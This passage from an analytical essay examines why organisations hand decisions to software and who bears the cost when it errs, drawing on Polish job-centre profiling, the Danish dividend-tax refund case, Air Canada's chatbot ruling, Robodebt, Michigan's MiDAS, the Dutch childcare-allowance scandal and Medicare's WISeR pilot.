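A deadline can have the same effect. According to the High Court's judgment in *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Lisbeth Rømer, the head of Denmark's dividend-tax office, had doubts in 2006 about a French firm's claim for a refund of 405 million kroner. At first she proposed paying it anyway, because the tax authority then had only 30 days to pay.

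Organisations may also want their staff to make the same decision in the same circumstances. The Polish labour ministry, for example, wanted job centres to follow more standard procedures. This is reasonable, given how widely the Miami asylum judges differed, and it doesn't require the standard decision to be better than the average of the decisions it replaces.

Avoiding blame is an older motive for handing over a decision. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, defended independent courts partly because a king could point to them when a necessary decision was unpopular. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue that an American president gets the same advantage from a central bank he doesn't control. They add that legislators sometimes pass a vague law and leave an agency to fill in the details, knowing that the agency will get the blame. A score can also shield an official from blame,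 as it apparently did for the Kentucky judges who became more lenient once a recommendation supported them.

Finally, some people have no choice about using a system. The examiners who use eCAT for American disability claims did not select it, and a Polish law required job centres to assign every unemployed person to a category.

An agency can buy software because it is cheap and also believe it is excellent. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that organisations are adopting language models quickly despite growing evidence that the models' recommendations can be unreliable. Some managers may know about this evidence and consider the savings worth the risk, while others may never have read it. The decision to adopt a model does not show which is the case.

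### A worse system that is worth buying

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year. Officials can process them for €40 each, and they wrongly refuse 5 per cent. A machine can process them for €1 each, and it wrongly refuses 8 per cent. Each wrong refusal costs the agency €200 in complaints and corrections, and costs the claimant €2,000. With these invented figures, the costs for a year are:

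| | Officials | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of processing | €4.0m | €0.1m |
| Cost of errors to the agency | €1.0m | €1.6m |
| **Agency's total** | **€5.0m** | **€1.7m** |
| Cost of errors to claimants | €10.0m | €16.0m |
| **Total for everyone** | **€15.0m** | **€17.7m** |

The agency saves €3.3 million by switching to the machine, while claimants lose an extra €6 million. The switch is rational for the agency, and its managers can make it knowing that the machine is less competent than their staff.

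They do need to believe something about it. If the machine's error rate is p, the agency's cost in millions of euros is

0.1 + 20p

which reaches the officials' €5.0 million when p is 24.5 per cent. The managers must therefore expect the machine to get fewer than about a quarter of claims wrong. That is the part of the case for "yes" that survives, and it is a very low standard of competence.

For the agency and the claimants together, the cost is

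0.1 + 220p

and this reaches the officials' €15.0 million when p is about 6.8 per cent. If the machine's error rate is anywhere between 6.8 and 24.5 per cent, the agency saves money and the total cost goes up.

The example leaves out some advantages of the machine, such as speed. Claimants may wait weeks for an official's decision but only a day for a program's. If the quicker answer were worth an average of €27 to each claimant, it would cancel the €2.7 million rise in the total cost. However, most of the people who gained from the speed would not be among the 3,000 extra people refused by mistake.

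### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers distinguish between trusting someone and merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that to trust people is to rely on their good will. Her example of mere reliance was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Because they relied on his habits rather than on any concern he had for them, they might have been disappointed if he had overslept one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

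On Baier's account, an agency can rely on software but cannot trust it in the full sense, because a program has no good will to count on. (Some people may disagree about language models.) Ruth, by contrast, was counting on the agency's officials to treat her fairly, and they can't pass that expectation on to a program. If the date check refuses her because of a hospital stay, she may well feel let down by the agency that chose to use it.

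Neither trust nor reliance requires a belief that things will go well. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Richard Holton described a drama exercise in which someone closes her eyes and falls for the rest of the group to catch her. He argued that she can decide to trust them without already believing that they will catch her. Reliance requires even less, since a man who climbs down a drainpipe to escape a fire relies on it completely, although he may think it will probably come off the wall and only has to believe that staying inside is worse.

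Benk and Sokol apply Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's idea to AI advice. They treat acting on a recommendation as a form of delegation, and trusting the system as only one of several ways to manage uncertainty. In their example, a hiker in fog reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures his head. The tool was competent at identifying the shorter path, but the hiker needed to know which path was better in a storm, or whether to turn back.

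An organisation can make the same mistake about its own software. The managers at Ruth's agency may sincerely believe that the program is competent, and it is competent at comparing dates. But they have delegated to it the decision whether she should get a benefit. So even a sincere endorsement may concern a different decision from the one the system is making. Benk and Sokol's paper offers an argument without new data, but it identifies a weakness in studies that count agreement, which is that they need a known right answer.

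### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

Poland's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, never had enough money to help everyone who registered. In 2011 fewer than 13% of unemployed people received help such as training or a subsidised job. From 2014 the law required the centres to assign each person to one of three profiles, and a computer program calculated which one.

The program used 24 pieces of information. Eight of them, including age, sex, disability and time out of work, came from the person's registration. A clerk collected the rest in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list, and the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points. The program weighted the points, added them up and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

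The profile determined what help people could apply for. People in the first profile seemed likely to find a job quickly and needed little help. Those in the second could apply for most kinds of support. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as a chronic illness or an addiction. They could in theory get special programmes, but AlgorithmWatch reports that job centres offered them little. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, gives the shares as 2, 65 and 33 per cent. About a third of the unemployed were therefore in a profile that offered almost no help, and the rules made it difficult to move to another. The unemployed had no right to know how the program worked, to challenge its result or to demand that a human intervene.

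Clerks could reject the profile, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 case in 100, and later research found a rate still below 4 in 100. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each case in detail. They also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, and they had to give a reason for changing a profile but not for accepting one. Some clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others treated it as one part of a longer assessment. A third group adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, sometimes by choosing the answers that would produce that profile. The statistics on rejected profiles would not include those cases, so they probably understate the clerks' influence.

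In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted changes to the system. Yet the centres that saw no use in it almost always did what it recommended. If they handled 44 per cent of all cases and made every rejection, then at the overall rejection rate of 1 in 100 they would have rejected about 2.3 per cent of profiles and accepted nearly 98 per cent. At the later rate of 4 in 100, they would still have accepted about 91 per cent.

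The comparison is limited because the evaluation's answers came from job centres, not individual clerks. A clerk could also find a profile useless because it told her nothing new, even if she thought it was correct. Even so, the acceptance rate is not a sign that the clerks believed in the system.

The ministry's position is harder to judge. Internal documents show that it adjusted the formula to put 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 in the second and 20 in the third. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. It did not use statistics to estimate how likely people were to find work. Before the reform, about 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority for help, far more than the centres could afford to help, and the ministry had little authority over how local offices chose among them. The program gave the ministry a way to ration help and influence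 those choices.

That doesn't prove the ministry thought the program was bad. The officials and job-centre managers who wrote the questions relied on their own experience, and some of them thought the answers would reveal who had registered only for free health insurance. They may have supported the system for rationing, while the government publicly supported it for tailoring help to people's needs.

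Unemployed people were subject to the program whatever they believed about it, because they had to register to get help and registration included profiling. Many tried to work out which answers would produce a better result. This became easier after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court and was able to publish the questions and scoring rules. People who game a score rely on it to respond predictably, but they can still think it is absurd.

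The answer depends on whose belief we mean. A deployer's decision to delegate implies at most a belief that the system is good enough for the deployer's own purposes. An operator who uses the system under orders need not believe in it at all, although some operators will, or will be subject to automation bias. The question hardly applies to a decision subject who can't go elsewhere, because she has not delegated anything.

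Poland's state auditors found that profiling was ineffective, but the program ended over a legal question. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the program could use, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

### Did the Danish tax authority rely on what people told it?

An authority that pays claims automatically acts on whatever applicants send, whether or not it believes them. A large sum of money has depended on the distinction between acting on a claim and believing it.

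Danish companies had to withhold 27 per cent of their dividends as tax. Some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, could claim the money back. They sent the tax authority, SKAT, a form and a note from a financial firm showing a payment connected with a dividend. Between 2012 and 2015, SKAT paid about 12.1 billion kroner, or £1.4 billion, on 4,170 such claims. None of them was valid under Danish tax law. SKAT sued a large group of traders and companies in London for deceit, so it had to prove that false statements in the claims had led it to pay.

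A single clerk, Sven Nielsen, processed well over 90 per cent of these refund applications, up to 80 a day. He checked that the applicant had sent the right documents and that the figures were consistent, and entered the details into a computer. The law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) describes the system as largely automated, but according to the judgment, Nielsen did the checking by hand. The judge, Andrew Baker, did not think this mattered, since Nielsen's job, like a program's, did not require him to consider whether a claim was justified.

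Baker accepted that a mechanical process can rely on a statement. Suppose an online form asks applicants to tick a box stating that they own certain shares, and the computer rejects any form without a tick. If the designers required the tick because they took it as a statement of ownership, they relied on that statement in advance, and each approval completes the reliance. No one has to think about the statement when the form arrives, because the necessary belief is the one the designers held when they set up the process.

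SKAT could have won on this basis, but it brought no evidence from anyone who had designed its process. The available evidence suggested that SKAT had not believed the documents established a right to a refund. The French firm in the 2006 case had claimed more than half of all the tax on a company's dividend, although another investor owned 88.2 per cent of the shares. Officials discussed the problem at length and eventually paid after receiving more documents. SKAT later simplified its form and stopped requiring the Danish company to certify that it had deducted the tax. In 2012 an official wrote that he did not dare put a figure on the losses from unjustified claims.

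The judge concluded that SKAT knew it was very likely paying people who had no right to the money. Its controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". He found that the statements SKAT complained about had not influenced its payments, and that nobody had made most of them. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2025) emphasises that he did not blame SKAT for failing to spot a fraud, which would be no defence to a claim of deceit.

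In the legal sense, an authority that automates payment relies on what people tell it only if it designed the process in the belief that they were telling the truth. In the everyday sense, SKAT relied on the documents completely, because it paid whenever they were in order. It let a procedure decide the payment of billions of kroner even though, on the judge's findings, its own officials did not think the procedure could identify valid claims.

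This conclusion is not final, because the Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027. Baker's findings about what SKAT believed also depend partly on senior officials whom SKAT could have called as witnesses but did not. Courts elsewhere have been more favourable to SKAT. Danish courts have convicted several of the defendants, and a New York jury awarded SKAT 500 million dollars against some of those involved, though Baker held that neither result had any bearing on the claims before him.

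SKAT also differs from the agency in the example of the 100,000 claims because it paid for its own mistakes, which gave it a strong financial reason to improve its checks. Rømer testified that people at the top had decided to wait for an international scheme, which did not arrive in time. Organisations evidently keep systems they doubt out of inertia as well as calculation.

### Who answers for a system nobody vouched for?

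In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that a chatbot suggested he could apply for the airline's lower bereavement fare after travelling. He booked, and employees later told him the airline did not allow applications after travel.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so Air Canada could have been liable even if every manager had distrusted the chatbot. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* notes that the airline had to pay $812.02 and did not try to explain how the chatbot worked or why it gave the wrong answer.

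Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That was the tribunal's interpretation of the argument, though many accounts report that the airline explicitly claimed its chatbot was a separate entity.

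Moffatt, unlike Ruth, chose to rely on a system and apparently believed it. He still did better in his case than Mr Pintarich, the Australian taxpayer, partly because the legal question was different. The Australian court asked whether an official had made a decision, so it helped the tax office that nobody had deliberated. The Canadian tribunal asked whether the airline had been careful, and the airline's lack of attention counted against it.

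A deployer can also try to move responsibility to the operator. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure that the system's design made likely, protecting the organisation behind it. This depends on treating the operator's approval as an endorsement. A Polish clerk who accepted a profile because she had no time to examine it will appear in the records as having agreed with it.

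Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that organisations now claim either that the system acted alone or that a human made the final decision, depending on which suits them. Her examples are Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from its chatbot, and Workday, which says that employers decide whom to hire and its software only evaluates qualifications. Each company made only one of these arguments, so the examples do not show a single organisation switching between them. Workday's defence may also be partly true, since some employers presumably look beyond its results. But Montgomery is right that a record of human approval reveals little unless it also shows whether the person could realistically have said no.

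### Should a deployer have to vouch for its system?

If delegation doesn't imply belief, one response is to treat deployers as vouching for any system they use on people, whatever they believe about it. A rule that depended on belief would favour organisations that never test their software, because they could honestly say they didn't know how often it was wrong. SKAT's indifference harmed SKAT itself, but when a benefits agency is indifferent, it is usually the claimants who suffer.

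In the example of the 100,000 claims, such a rule could change the agency's choice. If each error, by an official or the machine, cost the agency more than €1,300 instead of €200, the officials would become the cheaper option. The agency would not need to cover the claimants' full losses. If it had to refund the full €2,000, but only to people who complained successfully, it would still switch to the machine unless more than 55 per cent of those wrongly refused got their money.

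The rule would have to cover human errors as well, because a duty to vouch only for software could leave claimants with a worse service. Suppose a better machine wrongly refuses only 4 per cent of claims, and the agency must compensate people for the machine's errors but not for officials' errors. The machine would cost the agency €8.9 million a year, against €5.0 million for the officials. The agency would keep its staff, even though the machine makes fewer mistakes and would reduce the total cost from €15.0 million to €8.9 million.

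It is also unclear what the deployer should vouch for. It can't reasonably promise that every decision is right, since no official could. It could promise that it has measured the error rate for the decision it delegated, and that both it and the people affected find that rate acceptable. For Ruth's agency, this would mean checking how many people with a good excuse the program refuses, not how reliably it compares dates.

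Errors are hard to measure when people disagree about the right answer, as they may about what counts as a good excuse. Vardi and Sedoc propose testing the stability of a language model's recommendation in four stages. They ask the same question several times, then reword it or reorder the options, then add details, and finally move to a broader or related situation. If the recommendation changes at either of the first two stages, they consider it unsupported. In their trials, independent people tended to agree more with one another about recommendations that passed more stages. An agency could use such tests to check whether its model would treat Ruth's excuse differently on a second run. But the tests would not detect a model that was consistently wrong. A model that refused every late claim, whatever the reason, would pass all the stages because its answer would never change.

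Some deployers might prefer to admit that they have no confidence in a system. If a Polish job centre had 13 training places for 100 people, it could have drawn lots and told everyone so. It would then have vouched only for the fairness of the draw, which seems respectable. The same admission is harder to accept as an excuse when software is presented as assessing people. An airline passenger who reads that a chatbot may be wrong can telephone the airline or fly with a competitor, but if Ruth's agency prints a similar warning on its refusal letters, she has no other agency to apply to.

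## What has happened to people when such systems were wrong?

From 2015, the Australian government sent demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people on benefits, who had no other agency to apply to. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything.

### Australia: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The official inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, explains that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. People's benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they had to report every fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. A program compared the two records. If they differed and the person did not explain why, the program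 divided the annual figure by 26 and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose Daniel earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses his job and draws unemployment benefit for the second half. He correctly reports that he is earning nothing. The program calculates

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

and applies that figure to the months when he had no work. At roughly the rates of 2016, a single person with no earnings got A$528 a fortnight. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The imaginary A$1,000 therefore reduces Daniel's benefit by

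0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60

The reduction comes to A$6,793.80 over 13 fortnights, which the department now wants back. Daniel was entitled to the full A$6,864 he received, but he has to repay all but about A$70 of it.

Averaging can also understate a real overpayment. Suppose Mia draws benefit for half a year while earning A$1,000 a fortnight, which she doesn't report, and earns nothing in the other half. The government has overpaid her by the same A$6,793.80. But her average is only A$500 a fortnight, so the program calculates a debt of A$2,893.80. The method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but they are not usually the people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year.

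Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because Australia's tax and academic years don't coincide. A student who graduates in December and starts a job in January earns a full-time wage in the same tax year as her last months of student benefit.

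The recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five or six years earlier. If she didn't reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the department kept the averaged figure. It could then add a 10 per cent fee, deduct the debt from her current benefit, take her tax refund or pass her name to a debt collector. A Senate committee heard in 2017 that staff had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the new process opened about 20,000 cases a week at its peak.

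Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the inquiry's finding that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The exact number of deaths the scheme contributed to is unknown.

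Many people noticed the fault. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about the scheme in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaged debts in numerous cases. But the tribunal's first tier did not generally publish its decisions, and the government did not appeal, so a successful claimant had her own debt cancelled while the government kept using the method on everyone else.

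The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt against Deanna Amato was invalid. It later refunded about A$750 million. A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2021, or less than A$300 each if shared equally among 400,000 people. After the inquiry showed how much officials knew, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

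In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She had expected to find out how the practice became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

### Michigan: fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it produced claims that people owed money, but it also classified those people as dishonest.

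MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants had told the agency and what employers had reported. Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), alleged that it also averaged income, by spreading the wages employers reported for each quarter evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven in which she truthfully reported no earnings.

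After finding a mismatch, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to answer, but the agency often sent the questionnaire to an online account she had no reason to check after her benefits ended. If she didn't reply, the program recorded fraud. Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000, plus interest.

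Michigan Public's *Two people falsely accused of unemployment fraud can take case to Court* (2019) reports that the state seized money from bank accounts and garnished wages. WKAR (2019) adds that some people went bankrupt. A claimant named Vela told Michigan Public (2022) about working 12 hours a day with overtime, and hardly sleeping, after the deductions began. Meanwhile, the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

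The widely reported figure that MiDAS was wrong in 93 per cent of cases comes from an internal review, according to WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018). That review covered only about 22,000 cases, all of which the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced that the agency was working through about 28,000 more and had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year. Robert Charette gave fuller totals in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, where 85 per cent of the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an employee had some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false, or 70 per cent of these cases.

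The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued it, and refunded about $21 million, but it resisted paying anything more for the harm. Its lawyers argued first that the claimants had sued too late, which the Michigan Supreme Court rejected in 2019, and then that no law allowed them to seek damages, which the court rejected in 2022. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages around $6,700 each before legal costs.

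In 2019, one judge of the Michigan Court of Appeals blamed official policy rather than a malfunction, writing that the agency had deliberately adopted the system and "essentially ceded fraud determinations" to it.

### The Netherlands: everything back for a small mistake

Dutch officials used software to choose whom to investigate, but did much of the damage themselves. The state pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the national data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

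An official who found a mistake applied what became known as the all-or-nothing approach. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 in a year. The state pays €10,000, and she owes the remaining €2,000 herself, but she can only prove that she paid €1,500 of it. If the authority reduced her allowance in proportion to the costs she can prove, she would have to return

10,000 × (1 − 11,500/12,000) = €417

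Under all-or-nothing, she had to return the full €10,000, about 24 times as much.

Other practices made this worse. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes an "80/20" approach, in which officials acted against whole groups of parents and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding ones. Parents they judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence could not get a payment plan. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that parents lost the allowance without being told why, and that dual nationality was a ground for suspicion.

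Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) put the number of wrongly accused families at around 10,000. Later counts are higher. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) refers to tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019, some of whom lost their homes or marriages.

The same article says that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. It is less clear whether the scandal caused the removals. When Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it found no sign that the repayment demands had generally made child-protection measures more likely. Some parents firmly believe that the demands had this effect. Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at a later inquiry, were still trying to get their children back from foster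 care in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who didn't understand the rules. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of several hundred families in 2017. Some parents appealed, although DutchNews (2023) writes that they had no opportunity to, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The 2020 inquiry concluded that the courts had helped to keep the harsh practice going, beyond what the law required, and it criticised parliament and the cabinet for passing a law with no hardship clause.

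The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after pledging at least €30,000 to each family (DutchNews, 2021). Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation.

The 2020 inquiry didn't examine the risk profiles, because they were outside its remit. A second inquiry asked how the injustice could have happened. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports its findings that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help filling in forms, while stricter fraud laws made agencies punish innocent mistakes more severely. Software therefore also contributed separately from the score, by replacing counter staff who might have spotted a mistake before it was treated as fraud.

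### Medicare: asking a contractor for permission

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Its traditional form rarely makes doctors ask permission before treating someone. Since January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) has changed this for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

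In each state a private company reviews the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can request approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a ruling by Congress's audit office, Medicare will generally pay the claim if the company approves the request, but the regional contractor that handles payments has to deny the claim if the company refuses. The denial stands unless the patient or doctor appeals.

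The software compares a request and its medical records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, says that AI never makes the final decision to refuse payment and that a licensed clinician must recommend any refusal, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Neither CMS nor the companies have published figures on how often the software is right, so it is too early to say whether the AI has made many mistakes.

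#### What the records establish

The documents, most of which come from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, show delays. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS told the New Jersey company in February that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. CMS told the Arizona company that it had sent no such letters. In Ohio, an online portal was still not working a month after it should have opened. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona company said its problems had not affected clinical review.

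Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) adds that CMS required Virtix Health, the company in Washington, to submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines.

The records also show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. On those figures, about 22 of every 38 initial refusals were reversed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that private Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025. That figure covers all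 kinds of care, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so a higher refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong.

People in the six states also received less of this care. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared these states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, and found that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* notes that services outside the scheme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall may also include patients whose doctors decided not to request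 approval, and those patients would not appear in any count of refusals.

#### What people allege

The claims of injury rest mostly on individual accounts. Doctors in Ohio wrote on a feedback form that patients were crying in pain while they waited. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington who was unable to walk. A contractor refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took four more weeks. His wife says the clinic told them that the programme had refused every such request the clinic made.

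*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Cantwell, draws on a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington. The hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The senator opposes the programme and the hospitals lose business because of it, but their account of delays agrees with CMS's own letters. The letters don't show what happened to individual patients.

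#### How the companies earn money

Medicare pays its regional contractors the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it saves when a request does not end in a paid claim. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts that share at up to 25 per cent.

Suppose the share is 20 per cent and a doctor asks to perform a $5,000 procedure. The company earns $1,000 if it refuses and Medicare never pays, but nothing if it approves the request or the patient wins an appeal. (The real formula has further adjustments.) If one refusal in ten is reversed on appeal, the company still averages $900 per refusal. CMS also lowers payments to slow or inaccurate companies, but according to EFF only by 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave an average of at least $810.

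According to the newsletter, CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". A company that acted on that incentive too openly would risk its contract and its chance of joining later stages of the programme. Despite the incentive, the Ohio company told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

#### The official defence

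CMS has a serious reason for the checks. Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, when the average price per service was $21,200, up from about $2,300 in 2019, according to KFF figures in the Financial Express article. Federal inspectors suspected fraud. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, says in KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that the purpose is to protect people from unscrupulous doctors, not to deny care. The programme leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies.

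In the Federal Register (2025), CMS also cited an earlier scheme that required permission for regular ambulance trips, under which emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not rise. This is decent evidence about ambulances, but those measures would miss most of what the Ohio doctors described, because a person can spend two months in severe pain without going to hospital or dying.

The programme is still running. The audit office ruled in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first, but in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against considering a repeal. CMS has demanded corrections and threatened to withhold a company's pay, but neither step compensates patients who waited.

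### Which harms came from the software?

| | What the software produced | What made it harmful | Time to correction | Money paid back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An average income | People had to disprove the debt | About three years from heavy public criticism | About A$750m in refunds, A$587m in settlements |
| MiDAS | A finding of fraud | Silence counted as guilt, with a fourfold penalty | Under two years to stop, eight more to settle | $21m in refunds, $20m in settlement |
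| Dutch childcare | A risk score | Full repayment for small errors | About six years from officials' warning | At least €30,000 promised to each family |
| WISeR | A comparison with coverage rules | Late answers and disputed refusals | Continuing | No general compensation |

In Australia and Michigan the software mostly did what its owners wanted, dividing correctly and on time. The mistake was assuming that people earn the same amount every week. A clerk with a calculator who made the same assumption would have reached the same wrong debts, but far fewer of them. Australian staff had sometimes averaged incomes before Robodebt, but they had also asked employers for payslips and could review only a limited number of files. The software mainly increased the number of wrong debts, though it also removed anyone who might have phoned Daniel to ask when he lost his job.

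Michigan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much human involvement mattered. The computer decided 40,195 cases alone, and about 34,200 of those findings were wrong. Where employees took part, 44 per cent of findings were wrong. If employees had taken part in every case and made errors at that same rate, about 17,700 of the 40,195 findings would have been wrong, which suggests that removing them added some 16,500 false accusations. The estimate is crude because the two groups of cases may have differed. The 44 per cent error rate also shows that employees gave little protection when they worked from the same flags under the same rules as the computer.

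The Dutch harms depended most on policy. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a risk model that used no data on nationality and found every form with a mistake would have led the tax authority to ruin even more families, because fewer mistakes would have escaped notice. A proportionate rule would have helped at once, however accurate the model was, since a parent who owes €417 can usually pay it. The model did affect who suffered, by directing officials towards people without Dutch nationality. But officials pursued whole groups of parents, ministers ignored the warnings, and judges approved the results.

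WISeR's permission requirement and its payments for refusals could both have existed without AI. Many of the documented delays came from unfinished portals and missing letters, which are ordinary software failures. It is not yet known whether the AI also makes clinicians more likely to refuse requests. CMS could find out by having some clinicians review requests without seeing the AI's output.

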